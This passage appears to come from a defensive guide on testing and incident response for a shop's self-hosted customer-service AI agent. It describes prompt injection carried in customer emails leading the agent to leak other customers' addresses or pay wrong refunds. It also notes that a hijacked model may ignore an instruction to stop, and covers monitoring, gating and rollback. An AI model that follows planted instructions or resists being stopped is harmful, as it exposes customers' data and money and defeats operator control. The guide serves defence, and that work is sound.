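Ordinary emails belong in the same test, with the same settings. Otherwise the shop might tighten a filter until it stops every attack but also keeps the agent from answering customers. The sample should be fairly large. In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, a completion rate of 44% on 78 ordinary tasks had a 95% interval of 33% to 55%. With 400 old emails and a completion rate of 90%, the margin would be about three percentage points either way.

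The test should check whether money moved or data left, regardless of the agent's reply. Someone should also check a sample of the scores by hand. Two researchers on that study separately labelled 200 attack attempts, and their labels matched 96% to 100% of the automatic scores in each sample. An early check still led them to correct a scoring rule. The remaining disagreements showed that the automatic scoring could miss attacks that achieved the attacker's aim in different words.

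Any change to the weights, prompt, harness or tools calls for a new test, even if it is only compression or a small edit to the standing instructions. The shop can keep a fixed set of attacks and ordinary emails for comparing versions, and have testers write new attacks. After a minor change, such as a new filter threshold, it might first rerun the fixed set and call in the testers only if the results get worse. It should also schedule tests when nothing has changed, because attackers' methods improve.

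### Responding when no provider can patch the model

Suppose a customer complains that the agent's reply contained someone else's address. The person on call should immediately revoke the agent's access to refunds and outgoing mail. Staff can answer emails by hand while they investigate. Instructing the model to stop isn't enough, because a hijacked model may not follow the instruction.

Next, the shop saves the logs and the exact versions of the weights, prompt and rules before anyone changes them. The log has to show what the agent read before each action, because a record that the agent sent an email from its usual account looks normal. The five-country guidance warns that such records can delay detection. With the full prompts, the shop can search for similar emails and find other customers whose details may have leaked.

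The logs should also show whether someone planted an instruction or the model made the mistake on its own. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so an action caused mainly by prompt injection doesn't count. The shop should stop the agent in either case, but the repair may differ, because a better injection filter won't help if the model confused two customers.

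The shop must then recover wrongly paid refunds and tell the affected customers. UK data protection law normally gives it 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak that puts people at risk.

A company using a hosted model can wait for the provider to fix a flaw, though that may take a long time. Nobody will update the shop's copy of gpt-oss-120b, so the shop has to work out where the flaw is and what it can change.

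| Where the flaw is | Who can fix it | What the shop can do immediately |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a certain kind of planted instruction | The developer, in a later model; the shop, by further training | Remove the tool or data that the attack uses, or add a gate rule |
| The harness labels emails as user messages | The harness provider or the shop | Keep the agent off until the labels are right |
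| The filter misses the attack | The filter's publisher or the shop | Lower the threshold and send more emails to staff |
| The gate lacks a rule | The shop | Write the rule and test it |
| A recent change caused the problem | The shop | Return to the last version that passed its tests |

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, which sets requirements for Australian government bodies, calls for a way to stop agents quickly and restore the last known safe state. The shop can restore that state only if it has kept the earlier files. Rolling back won't help if the weakness has been in the weights since their release, because no earlier version is safe.

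Changing the gate is usually the best first repair. If the attack worked by putting an address in a free-text reply, the shop can allow only standard replies until it has a better fix. Fine-tuning the model on the attack takes longer, may not stop variations, and could weaken the model in other ways. Switching to another open-weight model also takes time, and many attacks work on more than one model. A shop that depends heavily on its agent could test a second model in advance.

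Before restoring access, the shop should repeat the original attack, have testers try variations, and run the ordinary emails again. It can then bring the agent back in stages, first letting it draft replies for staff and then allowing small refunds, while watching the logs more closely than usual.

The shop should also report the flaw to the model's developer, and to the harness or filter provider if their software contributed. The report should be private at first, because other companies run the same weights and publishing a working attack would help attackers before those companies could change their own rules. The developer can warn deployers and train the next model to resist the attack, but each company still has to protect the copy it already runs.
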